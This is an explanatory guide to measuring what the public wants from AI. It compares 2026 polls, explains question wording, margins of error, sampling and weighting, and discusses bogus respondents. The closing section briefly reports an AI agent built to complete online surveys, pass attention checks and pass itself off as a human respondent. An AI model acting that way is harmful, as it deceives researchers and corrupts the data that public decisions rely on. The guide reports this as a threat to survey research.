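# How to Measure What the Public Wants from Advanced AI

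## What counts as a public preference about AI?

A public preference about artificial intelligence (AI) is what the people of a country collectively want done with the technology, such as how fast companies should develop it, what limits governments should set, and which decisions should stay with humans. Researchers have tried to measure such preferences for more than a decade, mostly with surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. According to the review, the results are hard to use because "AI" can mean a chatbot, a face-recognition camera or a self-driving car, and because the technology keeps changing between surveys.

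The difficulty is greatest for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Survey questions usually call it "smarter-than-human AI" or "superintelligence". Most people know AI through chatbots and search engines, so they have to imagine superintelligence when a pollster asks them to judge it.

Even for the AI people already have, the best-known figures on concern and use seem to support opposite conclusions about whether the public wants it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of US adults feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, with most of the increase coming by 2023. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, although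 the wording of the question changed in between.

Many of the people who use AI also worry about it. In the survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, and so did 48% of those who use it every day. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes a similar mixture of use and worry in Britain, where half the public uses AI weekly. One possible explanation, which *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes to MIT Technology Review, is that people resent the way companies push AI into every part of life more than they resent the technology. That may be right, but counting users or asking about mood can't confirm it, because neither method separates attitudes to the technology from attitudes to how companies push it.

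### The usual proxies

An enthusiasm proxy is a figure, such as user numbers, investment or reported excitement, that someone takes as evidence of what the public wants. Alarm proxies, which use signs of alarm instead, fail in much the same ways. All of these figures measure something, but the inference from what they measure to a public preference needs checking.

User numbers count the people who opened a product during some period. The market analysts Sensor Tower, cited by *Media Monitor*, estimate that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May 2026. A monthly figure counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who works with the tool all day. It also includes people who had little say in whether to use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, and for some of them the employer will have made the choice. Above all,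 people who open a chatbot are choosing whether to use today's product, not whether companies should build far more capable systems.

Investment measures what investors expect to earn, which depends partly on what customers will buy later and hardly at all on what citizens would vote for. *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), an episode summary from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes venture portfolios as designed to back several conflicting outcomes at once, so investment is not a clear bet on one future either. Investment can also far outpace public enthusiasm. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles whom Futurism quotes from the New York Times, could not remember another boom "with such active hostility to it". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said early in 2026 that AI's spread through the economy felt "surprisingly slow", according to The Star's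 *Tech leaders are all in on AI, the public not so much* (2026).

"Excited or concerned" indices come closer, since they are based on questions put to the public. Pew Research Center (2026), the US polling organisation behind the 52% figure, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It randomises the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from being listed first. The question is about daily life, which for most people means existing products, and the answer shows only the balance of two feelings. Someone who is "more concerned" might want a ban, safety tests, or no government action at all.

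Such indices also lose information when someone reduces them to a headline. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example from the Office for National Statistics, in which the largest group of adults, 43%, said AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% saw more risks than benefits and 14% saw more benefits than risks. A headline saying that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would leave out that largest group.

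Social media shows what people choose to post and share, and what platforms then circulate. In May 2026, a video of a graduation crowd booing the property executive Gloria Caulfield for calling AI the next industrial revolution spread on social media. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) set the incident beside a Gallup finding that only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. The video is evidence about one crowd. The Gallup figure is much better evidence, but it doesn't show that the other 82% hate AI, since people who aren't hopeful may be bored or undecided.

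A petition doesn't show what share of the public agrees with it, because nobody knows how many people read the text and decided against signing. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The organiser's list of open letters, on the Future of Life Institute's website, gives 134,015 signatures. An apparently earlier count on the statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 collected by another campaign group. Both counts are large for an open letter, but campaigners seem aware of the limits of a petition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announced the petition for the institute and in the same headline cited a poll as showing that Americans "Don't Want It". The poll is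 separate evidence, and its value depends on its sample and wording. The choice of measure has some practical importance, because anyone applying the statement's condition of strong public support would have to decide how to measure that support.

Open consultations, in which a government invites anyone to comment on a proposal, attract people with a stake in the outcome. The UK government ran one on copyright and AI from December 2024, and its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* counts 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through an online form. Of those who used the form, 88% wanted stronger copyright law that would require AI companies to get licences, and 3% backed the government's preferred option, an exception for AI training that rights holders could opt out of (Complete Music Update, 2025). The headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI*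 described this group as "just 3 percent of the public". Rights holders had run a well-coordinated campaign against the proposed change, according to *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The responses are good evidence of what creators want and how strongly they want it. A random sample of British adults might well agree, but the consultation can't show that, and the 3% probably understates how many people would accept the government's plan or have no view on it.

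The newest proxy for public preferences is the synthetic sample, which some researchers create by asking an AI model to answer a questionnaire as if it were thousands of different respondents. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that these samples replicate human opinion poorly. They exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal, so they could overstate either enthusiasm or alarm about AI, depending on the question.

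### Four things a study might measure

Much of the apparent conflict between these figures arises because they are about different kinds of things. Research on AI covers at least four kinds.

A *feeling* about AI is an emotional response such as worry, hope or anger. People can have one without knowing about any proposal, and they can report it honestly in a few seconds.

An *opinion on a policy* is support for or opposition to something a government or company might do, such as requiring safety tests. Answers depend heavily on the wording, because a short question has to describe the policy and usually leaves out its downsides. Fathom, a US non-profit, designed the survey in *AI Governance* around this problem. Respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI by importance, then saw them with a trade-off attached (verification "even if it slows innovation", for instance),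 and finally chose between pairs of principles that might conflict. Fathom reasoned that legislators learn very little from near-universal support for child safety or accountability in the abstract.

A *considered judgement* is the view a person holds after learning about an issue and weighing arguments on several sides. It may match the person's initial answer or reverse it. An ordinary poll can't reveal which, because it records answers before that learning happens. Researchers who want considered judgements therefore have to give participants information and time for discussion, but the participants then no longer resemble the uninformed public.

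A *choice with consequences* is something a person does and has to live with, such as paying for a subscription, refusing a job or voting for a candidate. Economists call a preference inferred from such behaviour a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated one. Choices have an advantage over statements because acting on a preference usually requires giving something up. But a choice reveals a preference only among the options on offer, and most choices about AI so far are private. A driver can consistently buy a fast car and vote for a lower speed limit, because the purchase affects only the driver's own journey while the vote affects everybody's.

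The same office worker might feel uneasy about AI, tell a pollster that the government should license it, prefer a different rule after a weekend of hearing expert evidence, and use a chatbot every day because colleagues do. All four responses would be real, and a study that measured only one would be a poor guide to the others. Existing research covers them unevenly. In the surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% of questions dealt with what people know or believe about AI, 4% with emotions and 7% with behaviour.

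### What makes a measure good

Survey researchers judge a measure by several tests, and a measure can pass one of them while failing another.

The first is validity, which is whether a question measures what its author claims. User numbers are not a valid measure of support for building superintelligence, even though they measure use precisely. Survey questions can have the same problem. A respondent who reports "trust in AI" might mean confidence that a chatbot's answers are correct, or confidence in the company that runs it.

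A survey question is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. A steady national percentage is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because equal numbers of people may switch sides in each direction. Dreksler and colleagues note that public opinion research sometimes finds individuals' answers changing while the aggregate stays stable. A common remedy is to ask several questions about the same attitude and combine the answers so that random errors cancel out, but about 65% of the AI questions in their database stood alone. They add that researchers have done little to test whether measures of attitudes to AI are valid or reliable, which is a reason to distrust small differences between polls that use different questions.

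Another consideration is whether the sample is representative, meaning that the people who answered resemble the population in the ways that matter. Age, sex and education are easy to check, but interest in technology is harder to check and may matter more for questions about AI.

The last consideration is prediction, or whether people who say they support something later act accordingly. Dreksler and colleagues warn that support for a use of AI does not directly indicate an intention to use it, and that opposition gives no clear sign of how someone will behave in daily life or in politics. But a failed prediction doesn't always discredit the opinion, because someone may sincerely favour strict regulation and still vote based on food prices.

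### Samples, margins of error and experiments

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, typically because the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random. Many good polls now survey a panel of people repeatedly after recruiting them this way. These panels do not fully meet the definition because, as Pew Research Center (2023) points out, the pollster knows the chance of selecting each address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join.

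An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. These panels are fast and cheap, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in one. Gallup warns that they leave out some parts of the population entirely, in ways that are hard to define or quantify. Pollsters try to correct for this with quotas (so many women, so many graduates) or by weighting, which counts the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Of the 112 AI studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had the relevant information, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited online without any quotas or adjustments.

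The *margin of error* expresses how far a sample's result is likely to stray from the population's by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample it is

margin of error = z × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of respondents, p is the share giving a certain answer, and z is set by how sure one wants to be. Pollsters normally use 95% confidence, for which z is 1.96. It means that if they drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For 1,000 respondents of whom half say yes:

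1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 ) = 1.96 × 0.0158 = 0.031

or about 3 percentage points either way. A result of 50% is the worst case, because p × (1 − p) is largest there; at 10% the margin would be 1.9 points. And since n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. Small groups within a poll fare badly. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, gives the example of 200 Hispanic respondents in a sample of 1,000, for whom the margin is 6.9 points, in AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023).

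Real margins of error are usually wider than the formula gives, partly because weighting adds uncertainty. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, had a stated margin of 3.3 points, where the formula gives 2.6. A stated margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled. It leaves out errors from misleading questions and careless interviews, and AAPOR holds that no one can calculate a total margin of error for any poll. AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations* acknowledges that the figure pollsters publish is usually too small. The formula doesn't apply to opt-in panels. Some pollsters instead report a "credibility interval" for them, which looks the same but rests on assumptions that may be hard to check.

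Researchers use experiments to find out what changes people's answers. In a *split-ballot experiment*, they divide respondents into groups at random and give each group a different version of a question. A group that sees the plain version, or receives no extra information, serves as the *control group*, the baseline for comparison. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the wording. Dreksler and colleagues recount that in 2018 Zhang and Dafoe varied whether a question referred to AI, to robots or to both, and found little difference in which applications people thought used the technology.

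Splitting a sample makes estimates less precise. With 1,000 people in two halves of 500, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 6 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be noise. Random division makes the comparison between the halves fair even within an opt-in panel, although the same change of wording might shift the wider public's answers by more or less.

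## What do polls say people feel about AI?

In late 2026, more Americans feel negative than positive about AI, and good recent surveys mostly agree on that. They disagree about the size of the gap and whether a majority feels negative, largely because their questions differ.

To see how much the question affects the answers, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the statistics website Our World in Data. He excluded opt-in panels, which are the weakest samples. Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers, and the other four surveys used randomly recruited online panels. Much of the remaining disagreement between the surveys therefore probably comes from the questions.

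Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, with "equally" as the middle answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a joint project with Bentley University, asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to rate AI's likely impact on the United States over the next ten years, from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle.

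The other two pollsters offered no middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in "your day-to-day life". The fifth poll, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked whether AI is good or bad for society. ABC News reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

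| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Good or harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 | Good or harm in day-to-day life | 34% | not offered | 55% |
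| ABC News, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 42% | not offered | 57% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but only about four to three in the poll for ABC.

### What a middle answer does

On the three questions with a middle answer, 9%, 9% and 18% of people answered positively, compared with 34% and 42% on the two without one. The share who answered negatively varied much less, so a middle answer seems to take more people from the positive side than from the negative side.

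Ipsos has asked Americans about AI's effect on society both with and without a "mixed" option. With the option, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 10% called the impact positive, 35% negative, and a majority mixed. Without it, in the poll for ABC, the figures were 42% positive and 57% negative. If the two samples were equivalent, removing the option added 32 points to the positive side and 22 to the negative, which would mean that about three in five people in the middle lean positive. Comparing Gallup's figures with ABC's in the same way gives about two in three. These estimates are rough because the questions also differ in other ways and none of these pollsters assigned the two formats at random. A split-ballot experiment would be a much better test.

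A campaigner can therefore cite a question with a middle answer to show that hardly anyone likes AI, a company can cite a question without one to show that the country is divided, and neither would be reporting anything false. It is hard to say which format is fairer, because the middle probably includes people who are torn, who are undecided or who don't care.

The Quinnipiac University Poll avoided part of the problem by asking about excitement and concern separately. It found 35% of adults very or somewhat excited and 80% very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must be both. Pew's 9%, then, is the share of people whose excitement outweighs their concern, and many more feel some excitement.

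Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative, whatever the question format. Quinnipiac found that 38% of respondents were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited. In Annenberg's survey, 21% expected AI to have a very negative impact and 8% expected a very positive one. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

### How the mood has changed since 2021

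Pew has the most useful series on how Americans feel about AI because it has asked its question six times. The table, from McClain and Park, also shows the two age groups whose answers have moved furthest in opposite directions since 2023.

| Year | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
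| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, with a short definition at the start and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". That difference can't explain the jump, because Pew had already switched to the newer wording in December 2022, when concern was 38%.

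National concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Changes that large are unlikely to be noise, even in groups this small.

Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's results did not show this fall and rise over the same years, possibly because people can come to see some benefits in a technology without becoming less uneasy about it. The two series match closely for young adults, though. Gallup's figures for people under 30 were 30%, 27%, 36% and 47% from 2023 to 2026, dipping in 2024 and then rising steeply, as Pew's did. Because the two pollsters used different questions and panels, the shared pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

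Quinnipiac also found growing pessimism. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Some of the new pessimists may have been undecided before.

Opinion seems to have moved less within 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people in February–March and again in June–July, and the share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, well within sampling error. Individual answers were less stable than the overall share. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

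### Feelings outside the United States

Americans are gloomier about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that, across 32 countries, the shares of people who say AI makes them excited and nervous are now almost equal. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos also notes that people often feel both.

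In the previous year's edition, Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 online adults in 30 countries. In India, 65% said that AI products and services made them excited and 65% said that they made them nervous, so at least 30% must have said both. In the United States, 38% said excited and 64% said nervous.

International comparisons also depend on the question. Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more excited about AI, more concerned, or equally both. The median share who were more excited was 16%, and no country's share exceeded three in ten. Yet 69% of South Koreans had told Ipsos that AI products excited them. The two results are compatible because Pew found that only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, and most of the rest were equally excited and concerned.

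Two surveys give different impressions of how Brazilians feel about AI. Pew lists Brazil with the United States among the countries where concern is most common, at about half of adults. In the Ipsos survey, 57% of Brazilians were excited and 46% nervous, which makes the country look fairly enthusiastic. Some of the difference may arise because Brazilians who answer online surveys differ from those who don't, but a ranking of countries by enthusiasm still needs to use more than one question.

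### The 2025 contradiction between Ipsos and Pew

In 2025, Ipsos and Pew seemed to disagree about whether Americans liked AI. Ipsos found that 42% agreed and 41% disagreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". A couple of months later, Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned.

Ipsos and Pew asked about different things. Ipsos asked people to judge products, while Pew asked which of two feelings about a trend was stronger and offered a middle answer, which 38% chose. Ipsos's own data show how much this difference matters, since Americans were evenly split on benefits but leaned heavily towards nervousness. People can think something does more good than harm and still be nervous about it.

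The format of the Ipsos question may also have raised the positive share. Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. But Ipsos measured nervousness the same way, so acquiescence would have raised that figure too.

Asking about benefits and drawbacks can also produce a negative result instead of an even split. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 members of an opt-in panel to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of AI "for society". 25% said the benefits were greater, 36% said the drawbacks were, 20% called them about equal and 19% didn't know. Unlike the Ipsos version, this question mentioned society, offered a middle answer and a "don't know" option, and left out "products and services". Any of these differences could have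 made the result more negative.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to explain the contradiction. On 30 October 2025, it asked 500 US adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what kind of AI they had pictured. Most had thought of generative tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined AI in abstract or futuristic terms unrelated to anything they used.

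People's answers depended more on whose benefits and drawbacks they had weighed. Most considered only effects on individuals, such as whether AI saves them time or helps them find information. Of these, 62% said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. The remaining 36% of the sample had also considered society, and of these, 31% said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 39% disagreed. In interviews, this second group mentioned job losses most often, followed by privacy and surveillance, which many connected to an intrusive experience of their own. Several worried that the gains were going to large platforms and to people who were already well off. They also repeatedly mentioned misinformation and election manipulation.

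Second Raven concluded that the answers were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about", but the study can't show that because it didn't randomly assign respondents to think about themselves or about society. The two groups may already have differed. Someone who already dislikes AI has more reason to bring up its effects on society, especially in an interview after answering, when people are likely to look for reasons that fit the answer they just gave.

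The sample is another weakness. Second Raven calls it "census-matched", which means that it resembles the population on some traits, as opt-in online samples often do, but not that its members were chosen at random. The study also failed to reproduce the result it was meant to explain, since Ipsos had found twice as many people disagreeing. About 180 respondents considered society, and even in a random sample of that size, an 8-point lead would be within the margin of error for the lead (roughly 12 points), so it is safer to call that group divided than negative. The AI interviewer may also have pressed some people harder than others, and sorting free conversation into two categories takes judgement, whoever does it.

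A fairer test is to ask the same people both questions. In the ABC poll, 50% called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society, a difference of 8 points. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll of voters, 50% considered AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% considered it a good thing for society. So approval of AI seems to drop by around 10 points when the question moves from the individual to society, about a third of the 31-point difference that Second Raven found. The rest of that difference probably reflects differences between the people in its two groups.

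People don't always answer positively when asked about their own lives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do, and people may be happier with the AI they have than with the AI they expect.

Older experiments show more directly that the label matters. *Appendix C* of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI describes two experiments on 2,000 people. One randomly varied whether a statement said that AI, robots, or both should be carefully managed. Agreement hardly changed, and the finding that the term makes little difference comes from this question. In the other, respondents saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and picked out which of ten technologies used it. The term changed their choices for nine of the ten, including Google Search, film recommendations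 and driverless cars, but not for social robots. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and the associations must have changed since, but the results show that people can picture quite different things and still agree on a general precaution.

People judge some uses of AI much more favorably than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about thirteen areas over its two 2026 surveys. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Quinnipiac's respondents were evenly divided on AI in health care and strongly negative about AI in education. A single figure for feelings about "AI" combines these different judgments and depends on which uses each respondent happened to think of.

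Naming a popular product in a question may steer people towards more favorable answers. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America, and in December 2025, 41% of voters said good and 40% said bad. In July the split was 48% to 28%, so even a question with a concrete example can get very different results within half a year.

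The problem is worse for transformative AI, because respondents have no product to picture. Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. On a five-point scale, support for developing it averaged 0.24 points lower than support for developing AI. The correlation between respondents' two answers was 0.61. How people feel about AI in general is therefore some guide to how they feel about much more capable AI, but it is a poor substitute for asking them about it directly.

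### Which findings survive a change of wording

Roser's title, *No matter how you ask*, is a little too strong, because one of the five polls he chose also found Americans evenly split, 50% to 49%, on whether AI is good or bad for them personally. But more Americans are negative than positive when asked about AI's overall effect on the country or society, or about the balance of their own feelings. Strong feelings lean negative more consistently, even on ABC's question about personal effects, where 15% answered "extremely bad" and 3% "extremely good".

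Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, under almost any wording of the question. In Pew's survey, 71% of respondents expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years and 5% expect more. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79% expecting a reduction. Quinnipiac gave no time limit and found 70% expecting fewer job opportunities and 7% expecting more. Most people don't apply these predictions about the labour market to themselves, though. Only 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

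Democrats were 5 to 16 points more negative about AI than Republicans in the Pew, Annenberg and ABC polls.

The age pattern is less consistent across polls. Both Pew and Gallup find that young adults have become more negative about AI since 2024, but which age group is the most negative depends on the question. In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over are the most likely to say they are more concerned than excited, at 59%. In Annenberg's survey, they are the least likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, at 30%, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Older people may worry more about AI in daily life without expecting it to do the country much harm.

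Wording matters most when polls ask about human extinction. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned, according to Roser. In October the ABC poll asked how high the risk of human extinction from AI's growth was, and 33% called it high. A year earlier YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war. The surveys were done at different times with different samples, but most of the spread probably comes from the questions, since people can be "somewhat concerned" about a possibility without thinking it one of the likeliest causes of extinction. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That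 may be true, but the figure doesn't show how likely they think it is.

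## Who answers AI surveys?

A well-worded question still gives a misleading result if the people who answer it differ from the public in ways that affect their answers. Before any weighting, the size of the problem is

error = share who don't answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who don't)

In modern polls, most of the people a pollster tries to reach never answer, so accuracy depends on how much their opinions differ from those of the people who do. That difference is probably small on many subjects, such as fishing quotas, where there is no obvious reason for people who take surveys to have unusual views. The risk is greater for AI, because most polls about it run online, and people who are happy to fill in questionnaires on a screen are probably more comfortable with chatbots too. The bias could also run the other way if people who worry about AI are more eager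 to give their opinions.

### How people get into a sample

Pew's American Trends Panel, the source of the 52% "more concerned" figure, is a probability panel. Pew mails a letter and a small payment to randomly chosen addresses from a Postal Service list that covers 90% to 98% of the US population. The letter asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the household doesn't choose its most willing member. That person answers a recruitment survey and can then join the panel. For each later survey, Pew draws a sample of its panelists, sends them reminders, and pays $5 to $20 for a completed questionnaire. Panelists can also answer by telephone, as 126 of the 3,488 respondents did in June 2026.

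People drop out at every stage. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 12% of those contacted answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join agreed, 40% of joiners were still active by June, and 86% of the panelists sampled that month responded:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 = 0.031

About 3% of the people Pew originally tried to reach ended up in the results. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for the survey behind Pew's estimates of chatbot use. A low response rate doesn't prove that a poll is wrong, because the 3% may hold much the same opinions as the other 97%. But the published margin of error, 1.8 points in June, doesn't account for any difference in opinion between the two groups.

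People join an opt-in panel by responding to an advertisement that offers rewards for surveys. They create an account and answer screening questions that determine which surveys they can take. Pollsters often buy these respondents through intermediaries. For a test of opt-in data reported in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Pew Research Center got 11,114 respondents from the company CloudResearch, which had sourced them from an online marketplace. Nobody can calculate a response rate for such a sample to compare with the 3%, because nobody knows how many people ignored the advertisements.

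### What weighting can't repair

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether companies should develop AI faster. Graduates make up 40% of the population but 60% of the sample. To restore the balance, the pollster gives each graduate a weight of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 and everyone else a weight of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. If 50% of the graduates and 40% of the others say yes, the results are

unweighted: 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 40% = 46%

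weighted: 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 40% = 44%

The weighted figure is correct only if the graduates who answered think like the graduates who didn't, and the same goes for non-graduates. Now suppose that technology enthusiasts are three times as likely to answer as other people with the same education. Half of all graduates and a quarter of non-graduates are enthusiasts, but in the sample the shares are three-quarters and a half. If 60% of enthusiasts and 20% of other people say yes, the sample will show exactly the 50% and 40% above. In the population, though, only 40% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates would say yes:

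true figure: 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 30% = 34%

Weighting by education has reduced a 12-point error to 10 points. Adding age, sex and region would help only as far as they predict enthusiasm for technology.

Pew weights its surveys on an unusually long list of traits, including education, religion, party, voting record, volunteering and frequency of internet use. Volunteering is presumably included because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys. Internet use should capture part of the difference between technology enthusiasts and everyone else, but the list doesn't include interest in technology or use of AI. One obstacle to adding them is that pollsters can weight on a trait only if they know how common it is in the population, and censuses don't measure interest in technology. For internet use, Pew gets this figure from a separate reference survey, and it could in principle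 do the same for chatbot use.

Online surveys leave out everyone who is offline, which is a further problem for international comparisons. Ipsos, whose surveys supply many of the international figures on AI, cautions in its standard notes that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. If an online sample represents 60% of a country's adults, and 65% of the sample is excited about AI, the share of all adults who are excited could be anywhere from 39% (0.60 × 65%) to 79%, depending on what people offline think. If the sample represented 95% of adults, the range would be only 62% to 67%. Weighting can't narrow these ranges without assuming that people offline think like similar people online. Some of the enthusiasm that Ipsos finds in Asia and Latin America may therefore be specific to educated city dwellers.

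### Careless and false answers

Weighting also assumes that people answer sincerely, and in opt-in panels many don't. In its November 2024 test, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 opt-in respondents whether they had done four things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four questions. Pew calls people like this "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the rewards without trying to tell the truth.

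Bogus respondents tend to say yes. Before screening, 7% of adults in Pew's test answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, and removing everyone caught by the trap questions cut this to 1%. Such people distort estimates of rare answers far more than estimates of common ones. If 8% of a sample says yes to everything, a habit that 2% of sincere respondents have will appear to be shared by 10% (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02), while an opinion that 50% of them hold will appear to be held by 54%. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* therefore accepts that opt-in polls can work well for questions such as presidential approval, but warns against using them to measure rare behaviour or belief in conspiracy theories. An opt-in poll reporting that 8% of people have fallen in love with a chatbot would deserve much more suspicion than one reporting that half worry about AI.

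Inattentive respondents also favour answers near the top of a list. On an immigration question, 43% of Pew's opt-in respondents chose the stricter policy when it came first and 34% when it came second. Trap questions roughly halved this gap. Matching respondents to voter records widened it, because many genuine people refused to give their names and addresses.

Opt-in polls are especially unreliable for young adults, because bogus respondents often claim to be young. In an earlier experiment by Pew Research Center, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew and Gallup found the growing pessimism about AI among adults under 30 in randomly recruited panels, so bogus respondents are unlikely to explain it. An opt-in poll would be weak evidence for or against that trend.

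Large, established panels can also contain fraudulent responses. In 2025 the Bible Society published a report, based on YouGov polling, claiming that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The society withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the data (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). The claimed rise had attracted considerable press coverage, but NatCen's *No revival in sight* puts church attendance in Britain below its pre-pandemic level.

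### Answers written by AI

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in PNAS about an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. The agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, as reported in OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In the abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood rejects the assumption "that a coherent response is a human response".

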